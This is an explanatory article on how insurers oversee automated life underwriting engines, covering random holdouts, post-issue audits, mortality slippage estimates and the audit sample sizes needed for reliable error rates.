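# Human oversight of automated insurance underwriting: sample audits, continuous monitoring and escalation thresholds

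## What is automated underwriting, and where do people check it?

Automated underwriting is the use of software to decide whether an insurance company will cover an applicant, and at what price. In all underwriting, an insurer examines a risk, groups it with similar risks and charges that group a matching premium. Life insurers traditionally relied on a physical exam, a doctor's notes, and blood and urine tests, according to *Accelerated Underwriting*, a background page from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of American state insurance supervisors. A trained employee, called an underwriter, read the results and set the price. Many insurers now leave part of this work to an underwriting engine, a set of rules and predictive models that accepts, prices, refers or declines applications.

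An underwriting engine can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, so insurers have people check its decisions. They can audit a sample, or monitor every decision continuously and call people in when a measure moves too far. Both methods need thresholds to determine which cases and alarms reach a person. Life insurers, mostly American, have published the fullest data on how this works.

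### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a 38-year-old applies online for $500,000 of life cover lasting twenty years and answers questions about height, weight, smoking, illnesses and medication. Before assessing the answers, the software checks whether the product, the amount and the applicant's age allow a fast route. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), polled 30 American life insurers for its *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025). On average, 59% of applications passed this check, with a range from 15% to 100%.

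The engine then pulls outside data on the applicant: prescription history, driving record and any file at MIB, an exchange through which life insurers share coded information from earlier applications. All 27 companies in Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results* (AUW is short for accelerated underwriting) used these sources routinely. Over half also used credit data. Most used electronic health records, medical claims and old laboratory results, though often only occasionally. More than 40% of respondents ranked health records as the best protection against mispriced mortality, but only a quarter of programmes used them routinely. Insurers wanted records that covered more applicants, had fewer gaps and were easier to use.

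The engine then applies if-then rules. For instance, a rule might send the case to an underwriter if the prescription history shows insulin. A predictive model instead produces a score, such as the probability that an applicant who ticked "non-smoker" smokes. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends* (2025) describes Canadian insurers' use of such smoker models, and of others that screen for a misstated body-mass index. An applicant who passes can typically get a policy without a medical exam or fluid samples. Roughly two thirds of Gen Re's respondents used rules engines, and about as many used predictive models.

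The engine finally accepts, refers or declines the application. If it accepts, it places the applicant in a risk class, or price group. If it refers the application, an underwriter takes over and may order a doctor's report or laboratory tests. The engine declines applications outright mainly in programmes with no traditional underwriting route.

A straight-through case is an application that the engine decides without an underwriter looking at it. Accelerated underwriting is a broader practice in which the insurer waives laboratory tests and medical exams for applicants who look low-risk, but an underwriter may still make the decision. Klein and Li (2023), in *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, found that 54% of 24 life insurers ran a hybrid programme, in which an underwriter generally used health records or a doctor's statement, plus judgement, to decide whether the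 applicant could skip the tests. Waiving the tests saves time even with a person involved. In Gen Re's survey, the median decision took 7 days under accelerated underwriting and 22 under traditional underwriting.

Home and motor insurers follow a similar sequence with different data, such as the age of a roof or a driver's accident record. Their policies usually last a year, so they can correct a bad price at renewal, whereas a twenty-year life policy commonly fixes the price at the start. NAIC surveys found roughly similar levels of automated decision-making in life and home insurance. Automation varies more in commercial insurance. An engine can process a corner shop's application, but for a chemical plant, which has few close comparisons, a broker submits a thick file and an underwriter negotiates the terms.

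### What can go wrong

Insurers worry most about accepting applicants at too low a price. For example, an applicant with serious heart disease that no database shows may be placed in the best risk class. This is a severe error, meaning that the insurer accepted a case it would have declined, postponed or priced far higher with full evidence. Milder errors also matter because they are more common. Actuaries measure the combined effect as mortality slippage, the extra deaths expected, relative to full underwriting, from placing people in the wrong risk class.

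Engines also overcharge or refuse sound applicants. These errors are harder to notice because a healthy person who is quoted too high a price may buy from a competitor, and the first insurer then never learns that the person lived long enough to prove its engine wrong.

Underwriting can discriminate unlawfully even when each decision looks reasonable on its own. A model may treat members of a protected group worse without using group membership as an input, because another input, such as credit history, partly stands in for it. An underwriter reading a single file is unlikely to notice this, so somebody has to compare outcomes across groups.

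Errors can also come from faults in data or software. For example, a supplier may change its prescription codes, a software update may drop a rule, or the engine may match an applicant to someone else's record. A mismatched record harms one person, but a dropped rule affects every later application that it should have caught.

We can illustrate the scale of these errors with an invented company, the example insurer. It sells life cover and receives 40,000 applications a year. Its engine accepts 24,000 of them straight through (2,000 a month) and refers the other 16,000 to underwriters. Severe errors occur in 2% of the accepted cases, or 480 a year. The company audits a random 5% of accepted cases, which is 1,200 a year or 100 a month. All these figures are invented, and the 2% is not an estimate of any real insurer's error rate.

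### Why claims reveal errors so late

Waiting for claims is a poor way to check automated decisions in life insurance, because few policyholders die soon after buying a policy.

Suppose a correctly classed customer of the example insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, and a severe-error customer has three times that chance (both figures are again invented). If the engine had classed everybody correctly, the expected number of deaths among the 24,000 people accepted in one year would be 24 over the following twelve months. The 480 severe errors add 480 × 0.002, or about one more death. Nobody could detect that extra death in the total, because chance alone typically moves a count of 24 by about five in either direction, roughly the square root of 24.

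Five years of claims do not help much. Ignoring ageing and cancelled policies, the same group would produce about 120 expected deaths and five extra ones, but chance alone would typically shift the total by about eleven. By then, the engine would have accepted another 96,000 people under the same rules.

Single claims can be informative sooner. American life insurers can usually contest a policy during its first two years if the applicant misstated something important, so they look closely at deaths in that period. These investigations turn up too few cases to measure an engine's error rate. To measure that rate, insurers have to gather medical evidence on living applicants and ask what an underwriter would have decided with it.

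### Where a person can step in

Referral gives a person the earliest chance to act. The insurer sets a referral threshold, the point at which a single application goes to an underwriter. Setting it well is a separate problem. The underwriter can ask for more evidence and can override the engine by changing its decision or recommendation. The insurer has promised nothing at this stage, so mistakes are easy to correct. But referral covers only the cases the engine flags, and it doesn't flag the applicant with the hidden heart disease, whose application looks ordinary.

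In a random holdout, the insurer randomly selects some of the applications that the engine would have accepted and puts them through full underwriting before issuing a policy. Because the selection is random, the insurer can use the results to estimate the error rate among all accepted cases. It can also correct any errors it finds in the held-out cases before those policies are issued. Applicants selected for a holdout wait longer for a decision and often have to give a blood sample. Random holdouts were the most common control in Gen Re's survey, used by 59% of companies.

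A post-issue audit spares the applicant the delay because the insurer issues the policy first and checks it afterwards against further evidence, usually medical records. The insurer may choose policies at random or run a targeted audit of cases that look risky. But by then the contract already binds the insurer. It may be able to cancel the policy if the applicant hid a diagnosis, but if the applicant told the truth and the engine misjudged the risk, the policy normally stands and the insurer can only change the rules for later applicants.

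People can also respond when a measure of the whole programme reaches an alarm limit, the point that triggers investigation, more review or suspension. For example, if the share of applicants in the best risk class jumps from 30% to 36% within a week, an analyst might trace the jump to a broken data feed, and a manager might send all affected applications to underwriters until the feed is working again. Somebody still has to open the files to learn which policies are wrong, because the alarm only shows that something changed.

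### What "continuous review" can mean

Insurers and their suppliers use "continuous" for activities that have little in common. One is continuous monitoring, in which software measures all decisions as the engine makes them and people step in when a measure moves too far. These people mostly look at totals and trends.

A second program, perhaps a language model (software trained on large amounts of text), can also re-read the evidence in every file and flag decisions that differ from its own. Kristin Ringland, chief underwriting officer for the Americas at the reinsurer SCOR, says in Windsor Insurance's *Trends and Advances in Accelerated Underwriting* that insurers have begun to use AI to audit policies after they are issued. Unlike monitoring of totals, re-checking covers each case individually. But it is only as independent as its data, because two programs that use the same incomplete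 prescription history will miss the same illness.

Having a person read every file would take the example insurer 12,000 hours a year for its 24,000 accepted cases, assuming half an hour per file. That is the work of seven to eight full-time underwriters. If they read the files before the decision, the company would no longer have any straight-through cases.

Munich Re's *The future of underwriting* also describes underwriting itself as becoming more continuous, meaning that it extends across the customer's whole time with the insurer. This is about how an insurer follows its customers after the sale, and has little to do with checking an underwriting engine.

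### How much insurers automate now

In the United States, software alone decides only a small share of life insurance applications. Of the applications that Gen Re's respondents processed in 2024, about 12% were eligible for a fully automated path, 47% were eligible for accelerated underwriting that was not fully automated, and 41% went through traditional underwriting. Munich Re's autumn 2024 survey found a similar average acceleration rate without human review, at 11%. The average acceleration rate with or without an underwriter was 45% of eligible applicants, according to Katy Herzog of Munich Re in the Windsor Insurance interview. If both Munich Re rates share a denominator, people took part in about three quarters of accelerated decisions.

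The 11% replaces an older figure of about 20% from Munich Re's 2022 survey, reported in *Munich RE says electronic health records ‘underutilized,’ but hopes to change that* (Morgan, 2024). The group of companies changed between the surveys, from 31 to 27, so the size of the drop is unreliable, though some of it may be real. *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Goehrke, 2023) described a big jump in acceleration between 2020 and 2022, whereas the 2024 survey found minimal movement since 2020. Munich Re offers some plausible reasons for the plateau: insurers opened their programmes to larger policies, which engines pass less often; new health data revealed more conditions; and some insurers deliberately held acceptance down to limit mortality slippage.

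At 60%, the example insurer is far more automated than the average American company. Its rate is closer to that of a UK distribution platform, which reported 62% straight-through processing for income protection in undated figures published by FF News. The platform considers income protection more complex to underwrite than life cover. American insurers expect to automate more, and Munich Re's respondents predicted on average that 49% of their business would need no underwriter by 2030. That may be optimistic, since over 80% of participants in Munich Re's *EHRs in Focus* planned to decide cases from electronic health records without human review, but fewer than half of those expected to do it within one or two years.

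Figures for 2026 mostly measure the use of AI in general, which is broader than straight-through underwriting. In a Pacific Life survey of more than 100 executives, reported by Lisay in *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting*, around 20% said that AI was fully integrated into daily work, and a further 24% used it regularly as decision support. An underwriter who reads an AI summary before deciding would count as using AI, but the case would not be straight-through.

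Language models mostly do this supporting work. They summarise medical records and, in some early projects, suggest a risk class to the underwriter. Ringland told Windsor Insurance that insurers do not use AI for the underwriting decision itself, but she presumably meant language models, since in the same interview she described automated engines that make decisions using both rules and predictive models. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two thirds already used generative AI, though most of them were at the proof-of-concept stage.

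Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of steps rather than only drafting text, are rarer still. They accounted for 84 of the 957 uses that the European insurers reported, and most of the 84 were at an early stage, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Insurers expected wider use in underwriting within three to five years. LIMRA, a trade association for life insurers, summarizes an industry subcommittee's recommendations in *Agentic AI in Insurance*. The subcommittee recommends that people keep the authority to bind the company to a policy and to deny coverage, and that a person approve any irreversible or regulated action by an agent. Older underwriting engines do not meet that standard, because every straight-through acceptance commits an insurer without a person's approval.

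## How do insurers audit samples of automated decisions, and what have they found?

An audit compares the underwriting engine's decision about an applicant with an underwriter's decision about the same person. The engine uses the application form and a few databases, while the underwriter has fuller evidence. The errors an audit finds depend a good deal on when the insurer collects the extra evidence and how it picks the cases.

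### Holding out an application before the sale

After checking the databases, the engine would offer the best non-smoker class to the 38-year-old who applied online for $500,000 of cover. Before the offer goes out, the software randomly selects the application for a holdout. Some insurers instead select cases at fixed intervals. One company in the survey by Klein and Li held out every tenth case below $1 million and every fifth case above it.

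The insurer now orders the exam and laboratory tests that traditional underwriting requires for that age and amount of cover. The laboratory also tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. An underwriter reads the results and chooses a risk class, and this decision takes precedence over the engine's. If the results are clean, the applicant gets the offer the engine would have made, but later. Cotinine leads to a smoker's price, and signs of advanced kidney disease might lead the insurer to decline.

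The insurer also needs a usable record of the case. *Accelerated Underwriting: Checking the Gauges* (Pickett and Holt, 2019) advises insurers to store the class the engine would have offered, the class the underwriter chose, and the evidence behind any difference. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market* reports that some Canadian companies can't do this because their software doesn't assign a class to some of the cases it sends for testing. They can still compare group figures, such as the share of smokers among holdouts and among all accelerated customers, but that comparison is misleading if the holdouts are older than the other customers, as they often are.

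Timing also matters, because holdouts drawn before the engine's rules have run include people whom the engine would have referred anyway, such as an applicant who discloses diabetes. Errors in those cases reveal little about the policies issued without review. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* therefore recommends drawing only from cases that the engine would have accepted after applying every rule. In its earlier Canadian article, Munich Re preferred a more demanding design, in which the insurer marks the holdouts at the start but still runs every rule on them, so that it learns what each rule catches and what none of them catches.

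### Checking the policy after the sale

To audit the 38-year-old's policy after issuing it, the insurer would usually ask a doctor for a report. Of the 15 companies in Klein and Li's survey that ran these audits, 12 used doctors' reports and four looked up prescription histories again. Electronic health records are becoming more common and can reveal more than a doctor's report, because the search covers every participating provider, including doctors the applicant never named.

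Only 50–60% of medical reports come back within a reasonable time, according to Pacific Life Re's *Post-issue sampling* (2025), an article that promotes software for reading them. When a report arrives, an underwriter uses it to choose a risk class. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting: Mortality Slippage Study and Monitoring Best Practices*, recommend that an experienced underwriter read the file as closely as a new application. Even then, the result only approximates full underwriting, because a doctor's report almost never includes a cotinine test and may contain no blood results.

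Someone who suspects an illness may avoid the doctor until the policy is in force, so no database would show the illness at the time of sale. Pickett and Holt point out that a new prescription check some months later might reveal it.

If the audit shows that the insurer should have declined the case, the insurer may try to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. Of Klein and Li's 15 companies, five said they did this in all circumstances and ten in some. Several mentioned a legal or senior review first, and one rescinded perhaps one policy every few years. When the insurer lets a wrongly classed policy stand, Seeman and Herzog recommend adding a note to the file so that nobody later reinstates or reissues the policy without looking further.

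Eight of the 15 companies ranked finding misrepresentation or fraud as their first reason for running post-issue audits, while only three ranked checking their assumptions first. This purpose can affect the results. Munich Re found that post-issue audits lead to harsher risk classes than full underwriting does, so an audit is unlikely to help a customer who is paying too much.

### Choosing suspicious cases

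For a targeted audit, the insurer might choose policies sold by an agent with a poor record or flagged by a second prescription check. It then orders the same kinds of evidence as in a random audit. Insurers can also target cases before the sale, and Canadian insurers commonly use predictive models to choose applicants for extra tests.

Targeted audits find more errors per file than random ones, but they can't show how common errors are. Suppose the example insurer spends its 1,200 yearly audits on suspicious cases and finds 120 severe errors, a rate of 10%. If it applied that rate to all 24,000 accepted cases, it would estimate 2,400 severe errors, five times the true number of 480. It would also learn nothing about the 22,800 cases it didn't audit, which contain the other 360 errors. A random audit of the same size would find only about 24 severe errors, but the resulting rate of 2% would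 apply to all accepted cases.

An insurer can get some of both benefits by sampling certain groups more heavily, if it draws at random within every group and then gives each group its proper weight. Some insurers hold out a larger share of older applicants. An unweighted average of such a sample would overstate the overall error rate if older applicants are misclassified more often.

### The applicants whom audits leave out

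Even a random sample of accepted cases leaves out everyone the engine refused, so auditors can't use it to find refused applicants whom an underwriter would have accepted. They can use it to find accepted customers whom the engine charged too much, an error Munich Re calls a reverse misclassification.

This matters less where the engine refers doubtful applicants, because an underwriter then sees them. But programmes without a traditional underwriting route, such as some in Munich Re's 2024 survey, decline them outright. Nobody orders a blood test for these people, and PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* (2026) notes that insurers don't track what happens to applicants they decline.

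The omission can also distort an insurer's estimate of mortality slippage. Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, explain that the usual calculation ignores applicants whom the new process refuses but full underwriting would accept, which amounts to assuming that they were average risks.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the engine and full underwriting would accept the same 900 people. The engine alone would accept another 20, and full underwriting alone another 30. Suppose also that average mortality is 1 for everyone full underwriting accepts and 5 for those it declines.

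If the 30 people whom only the engine refused were average risks, the engine's 920 customers have an average mortality of (900 × 1 + 20 × 5) ÷ 920 = 1.09, or 9% slippage. But the engine may have detected a risk in those 30 that underwriters miss. If their mortality was also 5, the 900 people accepted by both methods must average about 0.87, because the 930 people accepted by full underwriting average 1. The engine's customers then average (900 × 0.87 + 20 × 5) ÷ 920 = 0.96, which is 4% lower than under full underwriting.

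An audit of accepted cases can't show which assumption is right. Fully underwriting a random sample of refusals would at least show the insurer how many people belong in the group of 30. To learn whether the engine or the underwriter judged these people correctly, someone would have to follow them until enough had died.

### How much insurers audit

Klein and Li's respondents held out an average of 8% of eligible applications in 2019 and 4% in 2021. Most of the fall came from one company, which held out 50% in 2019, the highest rate that year. Without it, the 2019 average would have been between 5% and 6%. The pandemic also contributed, because at least one insurer paused its holdouts and resumed them in spring 2022. Post-issue audit rates stayed between 4% and 6% throughout.

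These averages include companies that did no audits of a given kind. In 2021, eight of 22 companies held out no applicants, and nine of 20 did no post-issue audits.

Gen Re reported higher averages for 2024, with holdouts at 9% and post-issue doctors' reports at 11%. Those figures come only from companies that could estimate their rates, so they don't establish that auditing has increased. Munich Re reported that Canadian insurers held out about 5% of eligible applications for $500,000 or more in 2025. Post-issue audits are much rarer in Canada than in the United States. Only 19% of Canadian companies used or were considering them in 2024, while 63% of American companies already ran them.

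New programmes often audit far more than this. Seeman and Herzog describe insurers that check up to 100% of cases during a pilot and cut back once they are comfortable with the results. Pacific Life Re argues that 1% is too little for post-issue audits and that AI tools make 8–12% achievable, though it sells such a tool. A percentage also doesn't show how many files were audited. Samples are often small because of their cost, and PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* warns that this makes them a risky basis for pricing.

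### What Munich Re found in 33,000 files

Seeman and Herzog analysed random audits of more than 33,000 people in 30 American programmes. Insurers supplied the data to Munich Re over 11 years, and the applications dated from 2013 to 2023. Sixteen programmes contributed holdouts and 18 contributed post-issue audits, so four contributed both. Samples ranged from 74 to over 5,000 cases.

Overall, auditors put 81% of people in the same risk class as the accelerated process had. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, a follow-up on the same data, gives rates of 77% in holdouts and 86% in post-issue audits. Estimated slippage was still higher in post-issue audits (15%) than in holdouts (12%), because the errors they found were fewer but worse.

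Most of the differences found in holdouts were small. In about 70% of the unfavourable findings, people had received a preferred price when they should have paid the standard one. There were also nine times as many reverse misclassifications, which lower the slippage estimate.

A person's build was the most common reason for an unfavourable finding in both methods. Tobacco came second in holdouts but fourth in post-issue audits, because insurance laboratories routinely test for cotinine, whereas doctors may not know or record that a patient smokes. Holdouts also found cholesterol problems at twice the rate of post-issue audits.

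Post-issue audits were better at finding high blood pressure, since medical records contain past readings and diagnoses. They also found more undisclosed illness and substance abuse, which most often led auditors to say that the insurer should have declined or postponed the case. Munich Re examined in a separate study why insurers don't get the records before they decide.

Munich Re's 40% figure for tobacco misstatement is the share of tobacco users in the audits who had not admitted their habit. The data contained just over 1,400 confirmed users, so the hidden ones made up about 1.7% of everyone audited. The misstatement rate was one and a half times as high in holdouts as in post-issue audits, probably more because of the cotinine test than because of the applicants.

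Slippage was over 25% higher among men than among women, and it rose with age. It fell as policies got larger, perhaps because insurers demand more data and use more underwriters for large policies. Insurers that concentrate their holdouts on large policies may therefore be sampling the group with the lowest percentage slippage. This could still be reasonable, since one wrong decision on a $2 million policy can cost more than several on small ones.

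An agreement rate of 81% isn't a benchmark for every insurer, because the rate depends partly on how many risk classes the insurer uses. American companies commonly use four non-smoker classes and two smoker classes, so an auditor has many opportunities to disagree by one class. Canadian accelerated programmes typically have one class for smokers and one for non-smokers. A Canadian engine's decisions could therefore match its auditors' more often even if the engine were no better at detecting disease.

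These data end in 2023, and slippage had been trending upwards. Among programmes with several consecutive years of data, more showed a rise than a fall. Munich Re suggests that improvements to the engines may have been offset by applicants who had learned about the route without tests and answered less honestly. More recent figures are insurers' own estimates. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 66% of 26 companies put their slippage between 6% and 15%, and nearly a quarter put it higher. These estimates are broadly in line with the Munich Re results, although many of the companies presumably based them on the same kinds of audit.

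### Turning disagreements into extra deaths

To estimate slippage, actuaries assign each audit result a mortality factor. A factor of 2 means that people with that result are expected to die at twice the rate implied by the engine's class. The actuaries multiply each factor by the share of cases with that result, then add the products.

Klein and Li did this for the holdouts in their survey, using factors that they chose from experience and judgement. For 2022, when the companies reported what they expected for the year, the average shares give:

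8% × 0.75 + 71% × 1 + 13% × 1.25 + 3% × 2 + 3% × 2 + 2% × 6 = 1.17

Estimated mortality is therefore 17% higher than if all the engine's classes had been right. The table breaks down the increase.

| Result of full underwriting | Share of holdouts | Mortality factor | Points of slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better class than the engine gave | 8% | 0.75 | −2 |
| Same class | 71% | 1 | 0 |
| Worse by up to two classes or ratings | 13% | 1.25 | +3.25 |
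| Worse by more than two classes or ratings | 3% | 2 | +3 |
| Undisclosed smoker | 3% | 2 | +3 |
| Decline or postpone | 2% | 6 | +10 |

The 2% who should have been declined or postponed contribute 10 of the 17 points. The 13% with small errors contribute about three.

So the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. The 2% is rounded from a figure between 1.5% and 2.5%, which means these cases could contribute anywhere from 7.5 to 12.5 points. For the example insurer, which audits 100 cases a month, one more missed decline would raise that month's slippage estimate by five points.

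The factor of 6 is also uncertain, because insurers have little experience of people they normally decline. To study their mortality, PartnerRe matched the laboratory results of life insurance applicants tested between 2001 and 2018 with American death records. It compared people whose result on a single test would have led to a decline with people whose result was normal. The mortality of the first group varied widely around 550% of standard, the average PartnerRe had found in earlier research. The slippage in the table would be about 16% with a factor of 5.5, and about 15% with the industry's traditional figure of roughly 5.

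The average combines very different patterns. People with extremely high levels of GGT, an enzyme that can signal liver trouble, had sharply raised mortality that fell after the first years. People with a body-mass index above 50 had a steadier excess. Two insurers with the same number of missed declines could therefore see their extra claims at very different times. PartnerRe's sample is also an imperfect guide to the people who get past an underwriting engine. Prescription data may already catch many applicants with extreme results, and those who remain may be healthier or less well documented.

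Expressing slippage as a percentage also leaves out how much money the errors cost. In *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, Hu and Kocisak (2026) give the example of a 35-year-old man who buys a 20-year policy for $250,000. If the insurer puts him in the best non-smoker class when he belongs in the standard one, the error costs $69 in today's money. An insurer can compare that figure directly with what it saves by skipping a blood test. Hu and Kocisak recommend the dollar measure when the insurer wants to cut underwriting costs. They recommend the percentage when it wants to sell more policies, because the extra premiums can then pay for some extra death claims.

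### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

Klein and Li found that slippage from 2019 to 2022 averaged 15% in holdouts and 9% in post-issue audits. Munich Re instead found more slippage in post-issue audits (15%) than in holdouts (12%).

The simplest explanation is that different companies took part. Klein and Li's 2022 holdout average came from 15 companies and their post-issue average from six. Each company counted equally, whatever its size, and one had estimated holdout slippage of 70%. Without that company, the holdout average would drop from 17% to about 13%. A single company can't account for the whole four-year gap, but it can change these averages by several percentage points.

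The calculations also differed. Klein and Li applied the same six factors to every company. Munich Re used its own mortality estimates for each age, sex and risk class, and weighted cases by the present value of future claims. In Munich Re's calculation, the same error would usually count for more with a 58-year-old than with a 28-year-old, because the older customer's expected claims are larger.

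Audit results also depend on the evidence reviewed. A "post-issue audit" can mean reading extensive medical records or briefly rechecking prescriptions, which will probably miss more. Missing records can bias the result in either direction. People who rarely see a doctor have little in their files, so the sample may lean towards those with known illnesses. In holdouts, applicants with something to hide can withdraw before the blood test, so the audit can miss the worst errors.

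Munich Re has the better evidence on which kind of audit finds less slippage, since it reports that holdouts generally showed less even within the same programme. But only four programmes contributed both kinds of audit. I would put more weight on the difference in the types of error, because it follows from what each method can observe. A blood test detects nicotine and a medical file records an old diagnosis, regardless of which companies are in the sample.

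Results differ more between insurers than between methods. Klein and Li also asked reinsurers about their clients, and five reinsurers put slippage at about 1% on average for the clients with the lowest mortality and above 20% for those with the highest.

### Applicants who answer honestly, and those who leave

Holdouts may improve applicants' behaviour as well as measure it. When all applicants expected a medical exam, they had little reason to lie about smoking, a deterrent that actuaries call the sentinel effect. Accelerated underwriting weakens this effect, and an article from the Society of Actuaries (2019) describes the resulting rise in deaths as very difficult to estimate. A random holdout restores some of the deterrent, but only if applicants or their agents know a test is possible.

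The effect makes it harder to decide whether to test fewer applicants. Suppose an insurer holds out 10% of applicants for testing, finds few hidden smokers and reduces the rate to 2%. There may have been few hidden smokers because the insurer was testing 10%. If agents notice that tests have become rare, honesty could decline, and the insurer would have fewer test results with which to detect the change.

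Seeman and Herzog list deterrence among the likely reasons why holdouts show less slippage than post-issue audits. Deterrence could explain a difference between programmes that use holdouts and programmes that don't. Within one programme, all applicants face the same chance of a test when they fill in the form, so withdrawals are a better explanation than deterrence.

In Munich Re's 2022 survey, the average withdrawal rate among holdouts was 10%. Some of those who withdrew surely had nothing to hide and just disliked needles or delay. In Klein and Li's survey, the average was 13% among applicants eligible for accelerated underwriting and 15% among the fully underwritten. The surveys may have counted withdrawals differently, but a 10% rate isn't suspicious in itself.

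Withdrawals distort the measured error rate if the applicants who withdraw are more likely to be severe errors than those who stay. The example insurer selects 1,200 people a year, and about 24 of their cases would be severe errors. If 10% withdraw regardless of health, 1,080 people remain, with about 22 severe errors among them, and the measured rate is still 2%. But suppose the 120 who withdraw include half of the 24, because they know what the blood test will show. The insurer then finds 12 severe errors among 1,080 people, a rate of 1.1%. It has avoided selling 12 bad policies, but it now underestimates its engine's error rate by almost half. The rate is still about 2% among the other 95% of accepted applicants, who had no test to avoid.

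Pickett and Holt suggest comparing withdrawals with the rate before the accelerated programme began, and checking at what stage people drop out. If applicants in the best risk class leave unusually often when asked for a blood sample, the engine may be giving its best prices to people who don't deserve them. A post-issue audit avoids this bias, because the customer has already bought the policy and doesn't need to turn up for anything.

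### Using the results

A holdout costs the insurer money and irritates the applicant and the agent, so the insurer should use the results to improve its programme. Munich Re says it is unclear whether some insurers do. It says some run holdouts without analytical models or a clear way of turning the findings into new rules, better models or closer supervision of agents. Munich Re doesn't say how many insurers this describes, and it sells advice on the subject. Still, the complaint is believable, because an insurer can easily treat a holdout as a second check on one applicant and do nothing more with the result.

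Audit results can also be out of date by the time an insurer acts on them. In Gen Re's survey, 65% of companies had made material changes to their underwriting programmes within the past twelve months, so a year's audits may cover decisions made under two or three versions of the rules. Unless the insurer records which version was used for each decision, it may spend months fixing a fault that an update has already removed.

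## How many cases must an audit sample contain?

An audit's precision depends mainly on the number of cases it contains, although insurers usually describe their audits by percentage. The example insurer audits 1,200 of its 24,000 accepted cases. If the auditors find 24 severe errors, the best estimate of the severe error rate is 2%. A different random sample of 1,200 might easily have contained 18 or 31, so the insurer also needs to know which true rates are compatible with its result.

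### Number of cases and percentage of cases

Statisticians usually express this range as a 95% confidence interval. If the insurer repeated its audit many times with fresh random samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 24 errors in 1,200 cases, the interval runs from about 1.35% to 2.96%. The engine could therefore be making about 320 to 710 severe errors a year.

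A simple formula gives an interval of roughly the same width. For an error rate p and n audited cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Here that is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,200), or about 0.4 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.8 points either way. The interval of 1.35% to 2.96% comes from Wilson's method, which is more reliable when errors are rare. The table uses Wilson's method for other sample sizes.

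| Cases audited | Severe errors found | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 1.35% to 2.96% |
| 4,800 | 96 | 1.6% to 2.4% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval requires four times as many audits. An insurer needs about 750 audits for a margin of one percentage point around a 2% rate, and about 3,000 for a margin of half a point.

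The number of policies the insurer sold affects the margin of error only through a correction, which multiplies the margin by √(1 − f), where f is the share of cases audited. At 5%, the correction narrows the margin by 2.5%. An insurer ten times as large that also audited 1,200 cases would learn its error rate almost as precisely by checking only 0.5% of its business. But a small insurer that accepts 2,000 cases and audits 5% of them has only 100 results, and its interval could run from 0.6% to 7%. The percentage matters when the sample covers a large part of the business. Auditing 1,200 of 2,400 cases, for instance, would narrow the margin by 29%.

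All of this assumes random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check AI models' answers, calculates what a set of checked cases establishes without that assumption. By its reasoning, the example insurer's 24 findings would prove only that the total lies between 24 and 22,824, since any of the 22,800 unread files could be right or wrong.

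### When the audit finds no errors

Suppose an insurer audits 300 cases and finds no severe errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.8%. For the example insurer, 1% would still mean 240 severe errors a year.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If n cases contain no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and said it works for samples of more than 30.

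The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 50 of the 300 audited customers were over 60, the upper limit for that age group is 6%. This doesn't mean that 6% is likely. The same paper warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

An insurer can use the rule of three to plan an audit. If severe errors occur in 2% of cases, it needs to audit about 3 ÷ 0.02, or 150, cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error.

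### Why mortality slippage is harder to estimate

Estimates of mortality slippage are less stable than error rates because they depend heavily on a few missed declines. Their margin of error also has no exact formula. Holt and Shubert (2024), in *Confusing the Matrix*, recommend the bootstrap. For an audit of 300 cases, a computer draws 300 at random, returning each before drawing the next, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates slippage for this new sample and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how much chance could have affected the original estimate.

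Holt and Shubert, actuaries at the reinsurer RGA, ran 100,000 repetitions on invented data. Their audit of 300 cases gave slippage of 10.9%, of which just three missed declines contributed 3.4 percentage points. An insurer that had priced for 8% slippage could not have concluded from this audit that its assumption was wrong. When they multiplied every count by ten, making an audit of 3,000 cases with the same slippage, the result did contradict the 8% assumption.

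The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when the sample is small. If the auditors happen to find no missed declines, none of the repetitions will contain one either, and the range will be misleadingly narrow. Some actuaries deal with this by adding a few artificial cases to each possible result. How many to add is a matter of judgement, so Holt and Shubert advise testing how much the answer depends on that number.

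PartnerRe simulated groups of 1,000 policies, a common audit size, sold to 50-year-old men and averaging $1 million each. Based on its view of a typical current programme, it assumed that health data would catch 50–80% of the people whose laboratory results should lead the insurer to decline them, depending on the test. Nine such people got through in the median simulation, but five or fewer got through in one in ten simulations, and 13 or more in another one in ten. The extra claims would cut a target profit margin of 5% to about 4% at the favourable end of that range and 1% at the unfavourable end. Two insurers with equally good engines could therefore each audit 1,000 cases and reach quite different conclusions about their prices.

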